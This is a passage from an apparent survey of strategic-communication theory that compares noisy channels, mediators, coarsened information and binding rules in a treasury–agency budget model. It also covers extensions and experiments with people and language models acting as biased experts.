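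### Why noise and coarsening are not equivalent

Noise and coarsening both garble information on its way from the state to the decision-maker, but the table shows that they differ in more than where they are applied. At b = 0.1 the best channel loses nine times as much as five bands, while at b = 0.3 the channel helps and bands do nothing.

Suppose the budget office acts as a mediator and applies the five bands at b = 0.1. The agency is supposed to report its exact need to the office, which tells the treasury only the band. An agency whose need falls in the upper half of any band except the top one would then report a need in the next band up, just as it would if it had secretly learned its exact need under coarsening.

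An agency that knows only which band the need falls in must send the same report for every need in that band. Lying would help it in the upper half of the band and hurt it in the lower half, and at this bias the two effects cancel. Coarsening requires only that honesty serve the agency as well as lying on average within a band, while a mediator or channel requires this in every state.

The agency's information can be garbled with the rule that works best for a mediator. At this bias, that rule, from Goltsman and colleagues, recommends $10 million, $18 million or $66 million, the same three grants as the best noisy channel. Suppose the mediating office gives its recommendation to an agency that does not know its own need. If the agency passed it on honestly, the treasury would learn exactly what it learns from the mediator.

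But an agency that hears "$10 million" knows only that its need averages $10 million, so it would like $20 million. If it reports "$18 million" instead, it ends up $2 million short of that rather than $10 million short. The treasury would come to treat the two lower recommendations as one message and grant about $16.8 million after either. The treasury's loss would rise from 0.0300 to 0.0303.

The same recommendation works with an agency that knows its need because the agency and the treasury then have different information. With the noisy channel, the agencies that send "low" need $2 million on average and would like $12 million. The treasury grants $10 million because one in six of the "low" messages it receives is an error, and it can't tell which. That is $8 million more than these agencies need on average, which covers most of their $10 million bias.

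If the agency knows only the recommendation, it estimates the need to be the same as the treasury does, so it wants the full $10 million more than the treasury will grant. This is always the case under coarsening, which is why neighbouring averages must be 2b apart.

The difference is larger at b = 0.3. The best channel leads to grants of $30 million and $56.7 million, less than $27 million apart, whereas coarsening would need grants $60 million apart. An agency with no need is content with $30 million, but one that knows only that its need averages $30 million would like $60 million, so it would always claim the larger grant.

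Blume and colleagues assume that the expert cannot tell, when he chooses a message, whether it will arrive. The noise scheme needs this assumption, because an agency that needed $90 million and saw its "high" turn into "low" would try to correct the error. The scheme would then fail, just as it does when the treasury can spot the errors.

### Sensitivity to a misjudged bias

The comparison so far assumes the decision-maker knows the bias. Suppose she designs each method for a bias of 0.1 but the true bias is 0.15, so the agency wants $15 million more than the right amount.

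The treasury would set its ceiling at $90 million when $85 million would be best. Its loss is 0.0183, compared with 0.0180 under the best ceiling. In general, if the assumed bias differs from the true bias b by d, the error adds

bd² + d³/3

to the loss. (Here d is negative if she underestimates the bias.) Because d enters as a square and a cube, small mistakes cost very little. Even if the true bias were 0.3, a ceiling of $90 million would give a loss of 0.0633, still well below the 0.0833 with no advice.

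The five bands do much worse. Their averages are $20 million apart, but honest reporting now requires a gap of $30 million. The best the two parties can do is use two messages, one for the bottom two bands and one for the top three, which lead to grants of $20 million and $70 million. An agency in the second band has an average need of $30 million and would like $45 million, which is halfway between the grants, so it gains nothing by sending the higher message. The treasury's loss is 0.0233, compared with 0.0093 under three equal bands.

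Even that assumes the treasury has learned the true bias by the time it hears the report. If it still believes whichever of the five bands an agency reports, every agency below the top band claims the next one up, and the loss is 0.0353. A ceiling doesn't depend on how the treasury interprets a request, because the rule has already fixed the response.

The next table also shows the opposite mistake. The figures for noise and coarsening assume that both parties know the true bias when they talk.

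| Method | Designed for 0.10, true bias 0.15 | Best possible at 0.15 | Designed for 0.15, true bias 0.10 | Best possible at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy channel | 0.0428 | 0.0425 | 0.0306 | 0.0300 |
| Capped rule | 0.0183 | 0.0180 | 0.0090 | 0.0087 |
| Coarsening | 0.0233 | 0.0093 | 0.0093 | 0.0033 |

Coarsening is the most sensitive of the three methods to the size of the bias, but it can be the best choice when the bias is uncertain. Three equal bands keep the agency honest at any bias up to 1/6, so they lose 0.0093 whether the bias is 0.1 or 0.15. If those two biases were equally likely, no single ceiling could bring the average loss below 0.0133. A decision-maker who is unsure where in this range the bias lies should use fewer bands.

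The ceiling is better than five bands when the bias may exceed 1/4. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, a ceiling of $80 million loses 0.0100 at 0.1 and 0.0567 at 0.3, an average of 0.0333. Five bands lose at least 0.0433 on average, because they convey nothing when the bias is 0.3.

### Publishing news about the conflict

Sometimes nobody knows the expert's bias yet because it depends on future events. In Jain and Roy's budget model, the agency's bias depends on how the economy will do. The treasury can commission a public forecast before it asks the agency for advice. After the forecast, the agency behaves as if its bias were the average of the biases that are still possible.

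A forecast can't lower the expected bias on average. If one report lowers it, another must raise it, so the forecast only makes the expected bias vary between reports. Whether that helps depends on how the loss function curves as the bias grows.

Suppose the bias will be 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability. Without a forecast, the two parties act on a bias of 0.2. With an exact forecast, they act on 0.1 half the time and 0.3 the other half. The losses in the first table give:

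| Method | No forecast | Exact forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0.0608 | 0.0571 |
| Best noise or mediation | 0.0533 | 0.0500 |
| Capped rule | 0.0293 | 0.0313 |
| Coarsening | 0.0193 | 0.0433 |

These figures cover only the quality of the advice, not the forecast's direct use in setting the budget. Jain and Roy's expert always knows local conditions exactly, so they don't study coarsening, but the same calculation applies to it. The forecast does the most harm under coarsening because half the time it reveals a bias at which bands no longer work.

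With a mediator, the loss rises steeply at first as the conflict grows, then levels off. Spreading the bias out always lowers the average loss on such a curve, so Jain and Roy find that the treasury should publish the most precise forecast it can.

Under the capped rule, the first increases in the agency's bias do the treasury little harm. Each further increase does more harm than the last until the bias reaches 1/4, and after that each does less. If the forecast has no direct use and the bias can't exceed 1/4, the treasury should publish nothing. If the bias could be larger, the treasury may gain by announcing some of the cases in which the conflict is high, because it can then take away most of the agency's discretion.

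In one of the paper's examples, the bias is either 0.05 or 0.4, and the forecast also has some direct value. When the expected bias is above 0.1375, the best forecast has two possible reports, one that confirms a bias of 0.4 and one that leaves the expected bias at 0.1375. When the expected bias is below 0.1375, the treasury does best without a forecast.

Cheap talk is more complicated because the loss depends on how many messages the agency can send. Extra conflict raises the loss especially fast just below the bias at which the agency loses a message, and more slowly just above it. A treasury that expects the agency to be at such a threshold gains from a forecast that moves the agency below it in some cases and above it in others, so the best forecast never leaves the agency there.

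In the paper's main example, the bias is either 0.0249 or 0.26, with an average of 0.08. An exact forecast would allow five messages when the bias is low and none when it is high. The best forecast is deliberately vague. One report leaves an expected bias of about 0.027, which allows four messages, and the other leaves about 0.146, which allows two. With no forecast, the agency would send three.

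The total loss, which counts the treasury's error about the economy as well as about local conditions, is 0.0273 with no forecast, 0.0259 with an exact one and 0.0243 with the vague one. Compared with the exact forecast, the vague one improves the advice by more than it worsens the treasury's knowledge of the economy.

The treasury can avoid that loss by keeping the detailed forecast to itself and publishing only broad categories. The agency's incentives depend on what is public, and the treasury can still use everything it knows when it sets the budget. But the treasury has to commit to the categories before it sees the data.

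Jain and Roy also calculated the best forecast over a wide grid of possible biases. When the forecast had modest direct value, the best one was neither exact nor uninformative in about 38% of cases. It skipped a number of messages, as in the main example, in only about 4%. The gains from leaving the agency uncertain after both reports were at most about 10% of the treasury's loss. These results don't hold if the agency and the treasury babble.

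A binding rule is worth far more than a well-designed forecast in these examples and often makes the forecast unnecessary. In the main example, a treasury that can commit to a ceiling should not commission a forecast. Jain and Roy conclude that coarse official forecasts are most useful where fiscal rules are weak or absent.

### Combining the methods

Two cases from the standard model show how coarsening and delegation can be either substitutes or complements, as Ivanov found.

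At b = 0.1, suppose the agency knows only which of five bands contains its need and may choose any budget. It chooses $10 million more than the band's average. The treasury loses 0.0033 because the agency doesn't know its exact need and 0.0100 because the agency is biased, a total of 0.0133. The treasury would lose 0.0100 by delegating fully to an informed agency and 0.0033 by coarsening the agency's information without delegating, so combining the two methods is worse than using either alone.

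The result changes if the treasury can bind itself to a short list of budgets. If b = 0.3 and the agency learns only whether its need is above or below $50 million, the average need is $25 million in the low case and $75 million in the high case. Coarsening alone fails because an agency with a low need wants $55 million, which is closer to $75 million than to $25 million.

Suppose the treasury promises to grant $30 million after "below" and $80 million after "above". The $55 million the agency wants is now halfway between the grants, so the agency is willing to report honestly. The treasury pays $5 million too much on average after either report, and its loss is 1/48 + 0.05² = 0.0233. Its loss would be 0.0540 under a ceiling with a fully informed agency.

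The promise is also easier to keep, because the treasury would want to cut each grant by $5 million, whereas under a ceiling it would want to cut every request below the ceiling by $30 million.

The combination also helps at smaller biases. At b = 0.2, three equal bands with binding grants of $18.9 million, $54.4 million and $85.6 million give a loss of 0.0102, about half the loss from coarsening alone. The gain is smaller at b = 0.1, where six bands, each with a grant about $1.7 million above the band's average need, reduce the loss from 0.0033 to 0.0026.

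Coarsening can also be combined with a mediator, and nobody then has to obey a rule. At b = 0.3, let the agency again learn only whether its need is above $50 million, and report this to the budget office:

- after "below", the office recommends $35 million;
- after "above", it recommends $75 million with probability 3/4 and $35 million with probability 1/4.

The treasury is willing to follow both recommendations. Four-fifths of the $35 million recommendations are for agencies that need $25 million on average, and the rest are for agencies that need $75 million, so the average need is $35 million. An agency with a low need wants $55 million, which is $20 million away from either recommendation, so it has no reason to lie. The loss is 0.0458, lower than under the best ceiling for a fully informed agency.

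| Arrangement at b = 0.3 | Decision-maker's loss |
|---|---|
| Cheap talk, or coarsening alone | 0.0833 |
| Noisy channel or mediator alone | 0.0700 |
| Ceiling alone | 0.0540 |
| Two bands and a mediator | 0.0458 |
| Two bands and binding grants | 0.0233 |

Combining two methods doesn't always help. The best binding rule for a fully informed expert doesn't randomize, so adding noise to it can only do harm.

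The combinations with coarsening also depend on the agency not knowing its exact need. If it secretly learned that need while the binding grants were $30 million and $80 million, it would take the larger grant whenever it needed more than $25 million, and the treasury's loss would rise from 0.0233 to 0.0671. That is still better than no advice, but worse than a ceiling, which works even when the agency is fully informed.

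Coarsening can also be combined with further rounds of talk, and a few rounds can bring most of the benefit. At a bias of 3/14 (about 0.214), one report gives a loss of 1/48. According to *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*, two tests with a report after each reduce the loss to about 1/75, and an unlimited number of tests would reduce it only to about 1/76.

The schedule of tests in that paper is fixed in advance. Ivanov's *Dynamic learning and strategic communication* shows that a decision-maker who chooses an experiment in each period can obtain perfect information and reduce her loss to zero. But this stronger result relies on later experiments that respond closely to the expert's earlier reports. If he already privately knows whether the state is above or below some level, informative communication can break down, whereas the same knowledge does not change his incentives under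 the fixed schedule.

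## Whether the results hold outside the standard model

The comparison of losses so far assumes that the decision-maker can choose any action between 0 and 1, that the expert's preferred action is always higher than hers by b, and that every state is equally likely. The ranking of the four methods depends on all three assumptions, most of all on the range of actions.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the treasury must approve or reject a project that costs $50 million. The project's value to the treasury is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100 million. The agency knows this value and gets $10 million more from the project than the treasury does, so it wants approval whenever the value to the treasury exceeds $40 million.

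Plain advice works well here. If the agency says "approve" whenever it wants approval, the treasury has good reason to follow, because the projects the agency recommends are worth $70 million on average and the others only $20 million. The treasury's expected gain is then $12 million per proposal, compared with zero without advice and $12.5 million if it knew each project's value itself.

A mediator can't improve on plain advice if the treasury would follow it. Under any procedure he uses, each report leads to approval with some probability. An agency that wants approval picks the report with the highest probability of approval, p, and one that wants rejection picks the report with the lowest, q. When the treasury would follow plain advice, both parties do best with p = 1 and q = 0, which plain advice already achieves.

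A mediator can't help if the treasury would not follow plain advice. Suppose the projects the agency likes are bad for the treasury on average. Since p is at least q, these projects make up at least as large a share of the "approve" recommendations as of the "reject" ones. To follow the recommendations, the treasury would have to approve the worse group and reject the better one, which it won't do. If the treasury instead gains on average from both the projects the agency likes and those the agency dislikes, it approves everything.

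A noisy channel or a long conversation does no better, since a mediator could imitate either. Even a binding rule adds nothing. The treasury's expected gain rises or falls in a straight line with p and q, so its best rule is to follow the agency, approve everything or reject everything, and none of these requires a promise. (Whitmeyer's branch manager escapes this result because his message is costly.)

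Coarsening the agency's information is the exception. Suppose the agency learns only whether the project is worth more than $50 million. Below that level the average value is $25 million, or $35 million to the agency, so the agency recommends rejection and the treasury gains the full $12.5 million. The same cut-off works for any bias up to $25 million, and a lower one works for larger biases. At a bias of $30 million, a cut-off of $40 million gives the treasury $12 million, compared with $8 million from plain advice. The limit of 1/4 on useful coarsening therefore no longer applies.

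The agency may object, however, because at a bias of $10 million, coarsening reduces its own expected gain from $18 million to $17.5 million. Plain advice already gave it every decision it wanted. Arieli and colleagues prove that in yes-or-no decisions, a filter that helps the expert never hurts the decision-maker, but this case shows that the expert can lose from a filter that helps the decision-maker. The expert gains only if the decision-maker would otherwise have ignored him, as the buyer did in their art market example.

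They also give a fast algorithm for finding the filter that is best for the decision-maker, which uses two signals, "yes" and "no". States in which both parties want the same action get the matching signal. The algorithm first gives each disputed state the signal the decision-maker wants and checks whether the expert would report honestly. If not, it switches disputed states one at a time to the signal the expert wants, starting with those where the switch reduces her payoff least relative to what the expert gains. At most one state needs a random signal. With k states, the running time grows in proportion to k log k, about the same as for sorting a list.

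In the art market, the seller and buyer disagree only about good fakes. Suppose 58% of pieces are originals, 36% are good fakes and 6% are bad fakes. If the seller learned only whether a piece was an original, she would want to sell the fakes too, since six in seven of them are good. The filter therefore has to label one in six good fakes as an original. The seller is then indifferent about selling the remaining fakes, and the buyer still gains 0.28 on average from buying what she recommends. If the seller were fully informed, there would be no sale.

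Adding a second expert can help the treasury as much as coarsening what one expert knows. Suppose two agencies know the project's value and have the same bias, and the treasury approves the project only if both report a value above $50 million. Neither agency can gain by lying alone, so the treasury again gets $12.5 million, although the agencies could defeat the scheme by lying together. In *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)*, Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2022) work out everything a mediator can achieve with two experts and find that it is far more than with one.

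### Adding a third action

All four methods help in Myerson's pigeon example because Y is a compromise between X and Z. Without Y, the expert would prefer X in both states, and none of the methods would help. The payoffs below are gains, so higher is better.

| Method | Expert | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, or a reliable messenger | 1 | 2 |
| Pigeon that arrives half the time | 1.5 | 2.25 |
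| Coarsening | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Decision-maker's best mediator | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| Decision-maker's best binding rule | 1.5 | 2.75 |

The mediator's rule is as follows:

- after a report of A, he recommends X with probability 2/3 and Y with probability 1/3;
- after a report of B, he recommends Y with probability 2/3 and Z with probability 1/3.

After hearing Y, the decision-maker thinks A has a probability of 1/3, which makes Y and Z equally good for her. An expert in state B gets 4/3 on average whether he lies or tells the truth. An expert in state A strictly prefers to tell the truth.

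Several results from the standard model fail in this game. A noisy channel no longer matches the best mediator. If errors were equally likely for every message, an expert in state B would always send the message that leads to Y rather than risk Z. The expert and the decision-maker also disagree about how to garble the advice, since the former prefers the pigeon and the latter the mediator.

The best binding rule now prescribes X after a report of A and a coin toss between Y and Z after a report of B. The best rule without a coin toss prescribes Y after B and gives her only 2.5.

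Coarsening, the best method in the standard model at small biases, does only as well as the pigeon here. Under the best design, the expert learns that the state is A half the time it occurs and otherwise learns nothing. When he learns nothing, he puts the probability of A at 1/3 and is indifferent between X and Y, so he reports honestly.

### An expert who wants the same thing in every state

*The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026) studies experts whose payoff depends on the decision-maker's action but not on the state, such as a salesperson who wants a sale whatever the product is like. It compares direct talk, communication through a mediator who serves the expert's interests, and persuasion, in which the expert commits in advance to a test of the true state and the decision-maker sees the result.

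In their example, a seller knows whether a product suits general users or specialists. The potential buyers are two general users and one specialist, and each buys if the product has at least a 1/3 chance of suiting them. If the chance that it suits specialists is below 1/3, only the two general users buy. If it is between 1/3 and 2/3, all three buy, and above 2/3 only the specialist does.

Suppose the product suits specialists with probability 0.2. With direct talk, every message the seller uses must attract the same number of buyers, or she would send only the most popular one. The best she can do is two buyers. A platform that hears her report and garbles it can do better:

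- if she reports a specialist product, it announces "may suit either" with probability 2/3 and "for specialists" with probability 1/3;
- if she reports a general product, it announces "may suit either" with probability 1/3 and "for general users" with probability 2/3.

After "may suit either", the chance of a specialist product is exactly 1/3, so all three buy. Either report brings the seller 7/3 buyers on average, so she has no reason to lie. If the platform could test the product itself, it could announce "may suit either" for every specialist product and half the general ones. That would bring 2.6 buyers on average, but if the platform had to rely on the seller's report, she would always claim to have a specialist product.

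Corrao and Dai prove that this shortfall is general. With such an expert, a mediator does as well as persuasion only if direct talk does too. Under mediation, the expert's payoff can't be correlated with what the decision-maker comes to believe, since otherwise some reports would give him a higher payoff than others. An expert who could commit to a test could therefore make the favourable announcements slightly more frequent and the unfavourable ones less so, without changing the average belief. This would raise his payoff unless every announcement already gave him the same payoff, which is the condition for direct talk.

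A mediator beats direct talk only if a small change in belief helps the expert and a larger change in the same direction hurts him. In the example, the seller gains if buyers think the product is somewhat more likely to suit specialists, but loses if they are sure it does. The announcement "for specialists" therefore hurts her, but she needs it to be credible. If the product suits specialists with probability 0.8, a mediator adds nothing, because any shift in beliefs towards general users, however large, brings her more buyers than she starts with.

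The buyers also gain from the platform in the first case. If a suitable product is worth 1 and the price is 1/3, their combined surplus rises from 0.93 with no information to 1.02. But another equilibrium of direct talk would give them 1.03 while the seller still gets two buyers. So the mediator who is best for the expert is not always best for the people the expert advises.

Coarsening what this kind of expert knows doesn't help. The seller prefers whichever message brings the most buyers, and knowing less about the product doesn't change which message that is.

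For some experts of this kind, none of the four methods works. Suppose the agency wants as large a budget as possible. *Communication Protocols under Transparent Motives*, an earlier draft (Corrao and Dai, 2023), notes that direct talk then conveys nothing. A mediator fails as well, because the treasury follows its recommendations only if larger ones go with larger needs, and the agency would then always report the largest need. If the agency also values every extra million equally, even a binding rule fails, because every report must lead to the same average budget, which then can't depend on the need. The gains in the standard model depend on the expert having a limit to how much it wants.

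A mediator can regain its value in yes-or-no decisions when the decision-maker has private information. Corrao and Dai study a decision-maker who accepts or rejects a proposal by comparing it with an alternative whose value only she knows. The expert then cares about the probability of acceptance, which can take many values, so the problem no longer behaves like one with two actions. For some starting beliefs, a mediator makes both parties better off than any direct talk would if stronger evidence for one possibility can first lower and then raise the proposal's appeal, and if the alternative's value has a suitable distribution.

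The theorem about persuasion doesn't extend to experts whose ranking of the actions changes with the state, as the agency's does in the standard model. Corrao and Dai give a counterexample and leave the full comparison for later work.

### Other distributions of the state

The standard model assumes that large and small needs are equally common. In *Beneficial mediated communication in cheap talk*, Ivanov (2014) gives a more general condition for a mediator to leave the decision-maker better off than no advice would. He uses it to identify cases in which a mediator helps even though direct talk conveys nothing.

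With squared-error losses and a constant bias, the front-loaded noise described earlier works as it does in the standard model if the bias is smaller than the distance from the lowest state to the average state. In the standard model, this distance is 1/2.

Goltsman and colleagues report, without printing the proof, that their bound on mediation has a counterpart for distributions with a linear hazard rate, and that a rule of the same form is still optimal. Their argument can be repeated for a family in which the state exceeds θ with probability (1 − θ)ᵏ. The average state is m = 1/(k + 1), and the decision-maker's loss under any mediator is

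L = [k/(k + 2)] × [b(2m − b) + ℓ₀],

where ℓ₀ is again the expert's loss in state 0. Setting k = 1 gives the formula for the standard model. With k = 2, small needs are more common and the average is $33 million. With k = 1/2, large needs are more common and the average is $67 million. The table shows the treasury's loss at a bias of 0.2.

| Method | Small needs common | Standard model | Large needs common |
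|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.0556 | 0.0833 | 0.0889 |
| Cheap talk | 0.0556 | 0.0608 | 0.0467 |
| Best mediator | 0.0467 | 0.0533 | 0.0453 |
| Best ceiling | 0.0328 | 0.0293 | 0.0225 |
| Coarsening | 0.0156 | 0.0193 | 0.0155 |

The coarsening figures for the two new distributions use two bands divided at $40 million when small needs are common, and three bands divided at $20 million and $80 million when large needs are common. These are simple designs and better ones may exist, but the ranking is unchanged even with these.

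The mediator helps most when small needs are common, because cheap talk then conveys no information at this bias. He improves on cheap talk by only about 3% when large needs are common.

The largest bias at which each method works also changes. A mediator helps up to a bias equal to the average state, so his limit is 1/3 when small needs are common and 2/3 when large needs are common. Coarsening works up to 1/3 in both cases instead of 1/4, because the average states behind two signals can differ by up to 2/3. Near that limit, however, one of the signals almost never occurs. A mediator therefore keeps his advantage when conflict is high only if large needs are common enough.

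Goltsman and colleagues credit Kováč and Mylovanov (2009) with showing that the best binding rule involves no randomness in more general settings than the standard model. The three-action game shows that this result can't hold everywhere. A treasury that can choose any budget can grant a compromise amount directly, but a decision-maker with only three options may have to randomize between two of them to produce a compromise.

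### What remains unproved

Blume and colleagues found the standard model's best equilibrium at the best noise level, but the best equilibrium at an arbitrary noise level appears to be still unknown. An organization that can't adjust its channel therefore knows that some noise can help, but not how much it could gain from the noise it has.

It is also unknown whether a conversation with no fixed limit on its length can match a mediator when the bias is between 1/8 and 1/2. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) derives the best equilibrium within one class for biases between 1/8 and about 0.354, where Krishna and Morgan had already improved on a single message. The payoff in that class rises with the length of the conversation but doesn't jump when the length becomes infinite. Equilibria outside the class might still reach the mediator's bound.

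Corrao and Dai note that an expert who wants the same thing in every state gains no more from unlimited conversation than from a single message. The seller in their example would average at most two sales however long she talked to buyers, compared with 7/3 using the platform.

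## What experiments with people and language models show

Noise and mediation work only if the expert understands that the noise protects him and the decision-maker discounts what she hears by the right amount. In experiments, people do better at the expert's task than at the decision-maker's.

### Noise that protects the speaker

In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed a way to ask people about drug use, tax evasion or theft at work, now called randomized response. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2024), a short overview of this research, describes a version with a die. The respondent rolls it in private. If it shows 1 to 4, he answers the question "Do you have this trait?" If it shows 5 or 6, he answers the opposite question. A "yes" reveals little about him, but the surveyor can still estimate how common the trait is. If everyone follows the instructions and 20% have the trait, 40% will answer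 "yes".

Unlike a noisy channel, this method lets the speaker control the noise. He can ignore the die, so he needs some reason to be truthful. In *Eliciting private information with noise*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) therefore paid their subjects for true answers. The payment was too small to make honesty worthwhile under direct questioning, but large enough when the die made answers less revealing. Subjects told the truth more often with the die, even when the truth made them look worse.

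Truthful answering did not become universal, though. The game has many equilibria, and behaviour best fitted those in which answers are informative but not fully truthful. An earlier version of the paper, *Eliciting Private Information with Noise* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2013), reports that randomizing significantly reduced the information the questioner obtained.

Partial honesty can ruin the surveyor's estimate. If half of the people with the trait always answer "no", the share of "yes" answers falls from 40% to 33%, which is what the surveyor would expect if nobody had the trait.

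Noise can also backfire with respondents who have nothing to admit. In nine experiments reported in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) found that these respondents may worry that a harmless answer will look like an admission. Randomized response can then produce lower estimates than direct questioning.

Noise works better when the speaker can't undo it. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019) compared randomized response with "hard garbling", in which the survey itself alters some of the answers. Hard garbling improved the information, as theory predicts, and still did so under long-run equilibrium conditions. Randomized response at first did better than theory predicted. But when subjects could learn from other people's results, their behaviour moved to the equilibrium, in which randomized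 response has no effect. Chassang and Zehnder conclude that organizations cannot use randomized response systematically.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested hard garbling in phone surveys of workers at a large Bangladeshi garment manufacturer. The survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had complained. Reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5% to about 5.9%, of sexual harassment from 1.8% to about 6.7%, and of threatening behaviour from 9.9% to about 14%. This is strong evidence that noise can protect a speaker, but weaker evidence about biased advice, because these workers had a reason to stay silent rather than to exaggerate.

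### Advice through a mediator

Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Mediated Talk*, tested a game much like Myerson's pigeon example. They recruited 456 undergraduates in Hong Kong for 25 sessions. Half played the expert and half the decision-maker, and each played 60 rounds with randomly chosen partners. The two states were equally likely, and the payoffs were as follows, with the expert's first:

| | Action L | Action C | Action R |
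|---|---|---|---|
| State s | 110, 120 | 10, 0 | 60, 100 |
| State t | 80, 0 | 10, 120 | 130, 90 |

With no information, the decision-maker does best by choosing R, and each party gets 95 on average. As in Myerson's game, messages that arrive intact convey no information, because an expert in state t sends the message for s to avoid C.

In the mediated version, a computer passed on every "t" but changed half of the "s" messages to "t". If experts are truthful, the chance that the state is s when she receives a "t" is one in three, so R is her best response. An expert in state t can safely tell the truth. The table compares this prediction with the last ten rounds.

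| | Direct, predicted | Direct, observed | Mediated, predicted | Mediated, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tells the truth in state t | 0% | 12% | 100% | 75% |
| Decision-maker answers "s" with L | 0% | 13% | 100% | 68% |
| Expert's average payoff | 95 | 80.9 | 107.5 | 85.8 |
| Decision-maker's average payoff | 95 | 85.6 | 100 | 90.4 |

With the mediator, experts told the truth in state t six times as often, and decision-makers gained 4.8 points, close to the 5 that theory predicts. But the decision-makers still earned less than the 95 points they could have expected from choosing R in every round.

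The subjects who received the messages made two mistakes, both from reading too much into them. After the message "t", 23% chose C. This is a mistake whatever the experts do, because the probability of state t is then at most 67%, and C is better than R only when that probability is above 77%. Blume, Lai and Lim suggest that about a fifth of the subjects played as if there were no mediator.

The other mistake, which is harder to see, was choosing L after the message "s". A quarter of the experts in state t still sent "s", so the message was true only about 80% of the time. At that rate L is worth 95.8 points and R is worth 98, so a decision-maker who knew how often experts lied would have done slightly better by ignoring the message and choosing R. L is the better choice only if fewer than about 22% of the experts in state t lie.

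The mediator passed on 50% of the "s" messages. Passing on 70% would have been best for the decision-maker, but it would have left her indifferent between C and R after a "t", so the researchers avoided that rule to keep the incentives clear. Subjects behaved in much the same way whether the messages described the state or recommended an action.

Some experts also fail to understand that they can make a commitment that would help them. In an experiment by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), experts chose in advance how they would report, and the researchers varied how much the experts could revise their messages later. According to the 2024 overview by Blume, Lai and Lim, stronger commitment led experts to convey more information, but some behaved as if they could not commit at all.

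### A mediator between two opponents

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) studies two subjects who negotiate over a resource. Each privately knows whether he is strong or weak. If they fail to agree, they fight, which destroys part of the resource. A strong side takes all that remains if the other is weak, and sides of equal strength share it.

Suppose the resource is worth $100 and a fight would leave $70. A strong side that knows its opponent is weak would rather fight for $70 than accept $50. Against another strong side it would get only $35 by fighting, so it would accept the $50. If it doesn't know its opponent's strength, it accepts $50 when the chance of a strong opponent is at least 4/7.

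A mediator can exploit this uncertainty. Each side privately tells the mediator how strong it is, and the mediator recommends a division that either side may reject. If he recommends an equal split to two strong sides, and sometimes to a strong and a weak one, a strong side offered that split can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. He must also sometimes refuse to mediate after a side claims to be strong, or weak sides would claim to be strong too. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) proved that, under some conditions, such a mediator achieves peace more often than direct talk can.

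In the experiment, a computer followed the best possible program, which the subjects knew. They were significantly more truthful with the computer than with each other, and in particular more willing to admit weakness, but peace was no more frequent.

Casella and colleagues give several reasons. The same program allows many equilibria, with very different rates of truth-telling and peace, and nothing guides the subjects to the best one. The best equilibrium is also fragile, because the program gives a strong side only just enough reason to accept an equal split. In the example above, it would make the chance of a strong opponent exactly 4/7. If even a few weak sides claim to be strong, the chance falls below 4/7 and every strong side should fight. The subjects rejected fewer recommendations than this reasoning implies, but enough to cancel the mediator's advantage.

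Mistakes also did little harm to the subjects who made them. Two-thirds of the weak subjects lost no more than 5% through their choices. If they had played at random, only 10% to 20% would have done so well. Together, though, these mistakes led to many more fights. Peace was also no more frequent in a version where the best program did not require secrecy, so fragile secrecy is not the whole explanation.

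Mediating this game is harder than mediating one-sided advice because both parties have secrets, both must accept the recommendation, and each can only accept or fight. A treasury that can choose any budget can adjust to a few lies. Under the budget office's rule for a bias of 0.2, if 5% of the agencies that need less than $20 million claim to need more, the treasury's best response to the lower recommendation rises from $20 million to $20.4 million, and its best response to the higher one falls from $60 million to $59.4 million. The sudden collapse is therefore a greater danger where the decision-maker has only a few options, as in *Mediated Talk*.

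### People reveal more than theory predicts

People in cheap-talk experiments often convey more information than the most informative equilibrium allows. Cai and Wang (2006), cited in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), found this in a laboratory version of the Crawford–Sobel game. Their subjects also conveyed less as the conflict of interest grew, as theory predicts. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that the excess persists when subjects write their own text instead of sending numbers, and that free text benefits experts more than decision-makers.

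This leaves less for any of the four methods to improve. At a bias of 0.1, the best noise or mediation lowers the predicted loss by only about 3%, so even slightly more honesty than theory predicts would help more than either. The predicted gains from coarsening and from a binding rule are larger, and could remain even if experts were much more honest than predicted.

That honesty can fade with experience. In the direct version of *Mediated Talk*, experts in state t told the truth 39% of the time in the first ten rounds and 12% in the last ten, compared with 79% and 75% with the mediator. Even in the first ten rounds, decision-makers did better with the mediator, averaging 90.0 points compared with 84.7 without it, a slightly larger gap than in the last ten. Without the mediator, most experts in state t were already sending "s" in those early rounds, and decision-makers answered that message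 with L about half the time.

### Language models as biased experts

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put language models in the expert's role in the standard model. Each language model was given the state to six decimal places, the bias and both parties' payoff rules, and then sent one short message. The researchers tested four ordinary instruction-tuned models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) and four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). They used five levels of bias and 200 states for each combination of model, bias and instruction wording, and collected 39,569 messages. They left Llama out of the averages because 16% of its messages broke the required format.

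They scored the messages from 0 to 1 for how much they revealed, where 0 means no information and 1 means the messages show which of twenty equal bands contains the state.

| Bias (b) | Most messages possible in equilibrium | Score in that equilibrium | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
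| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

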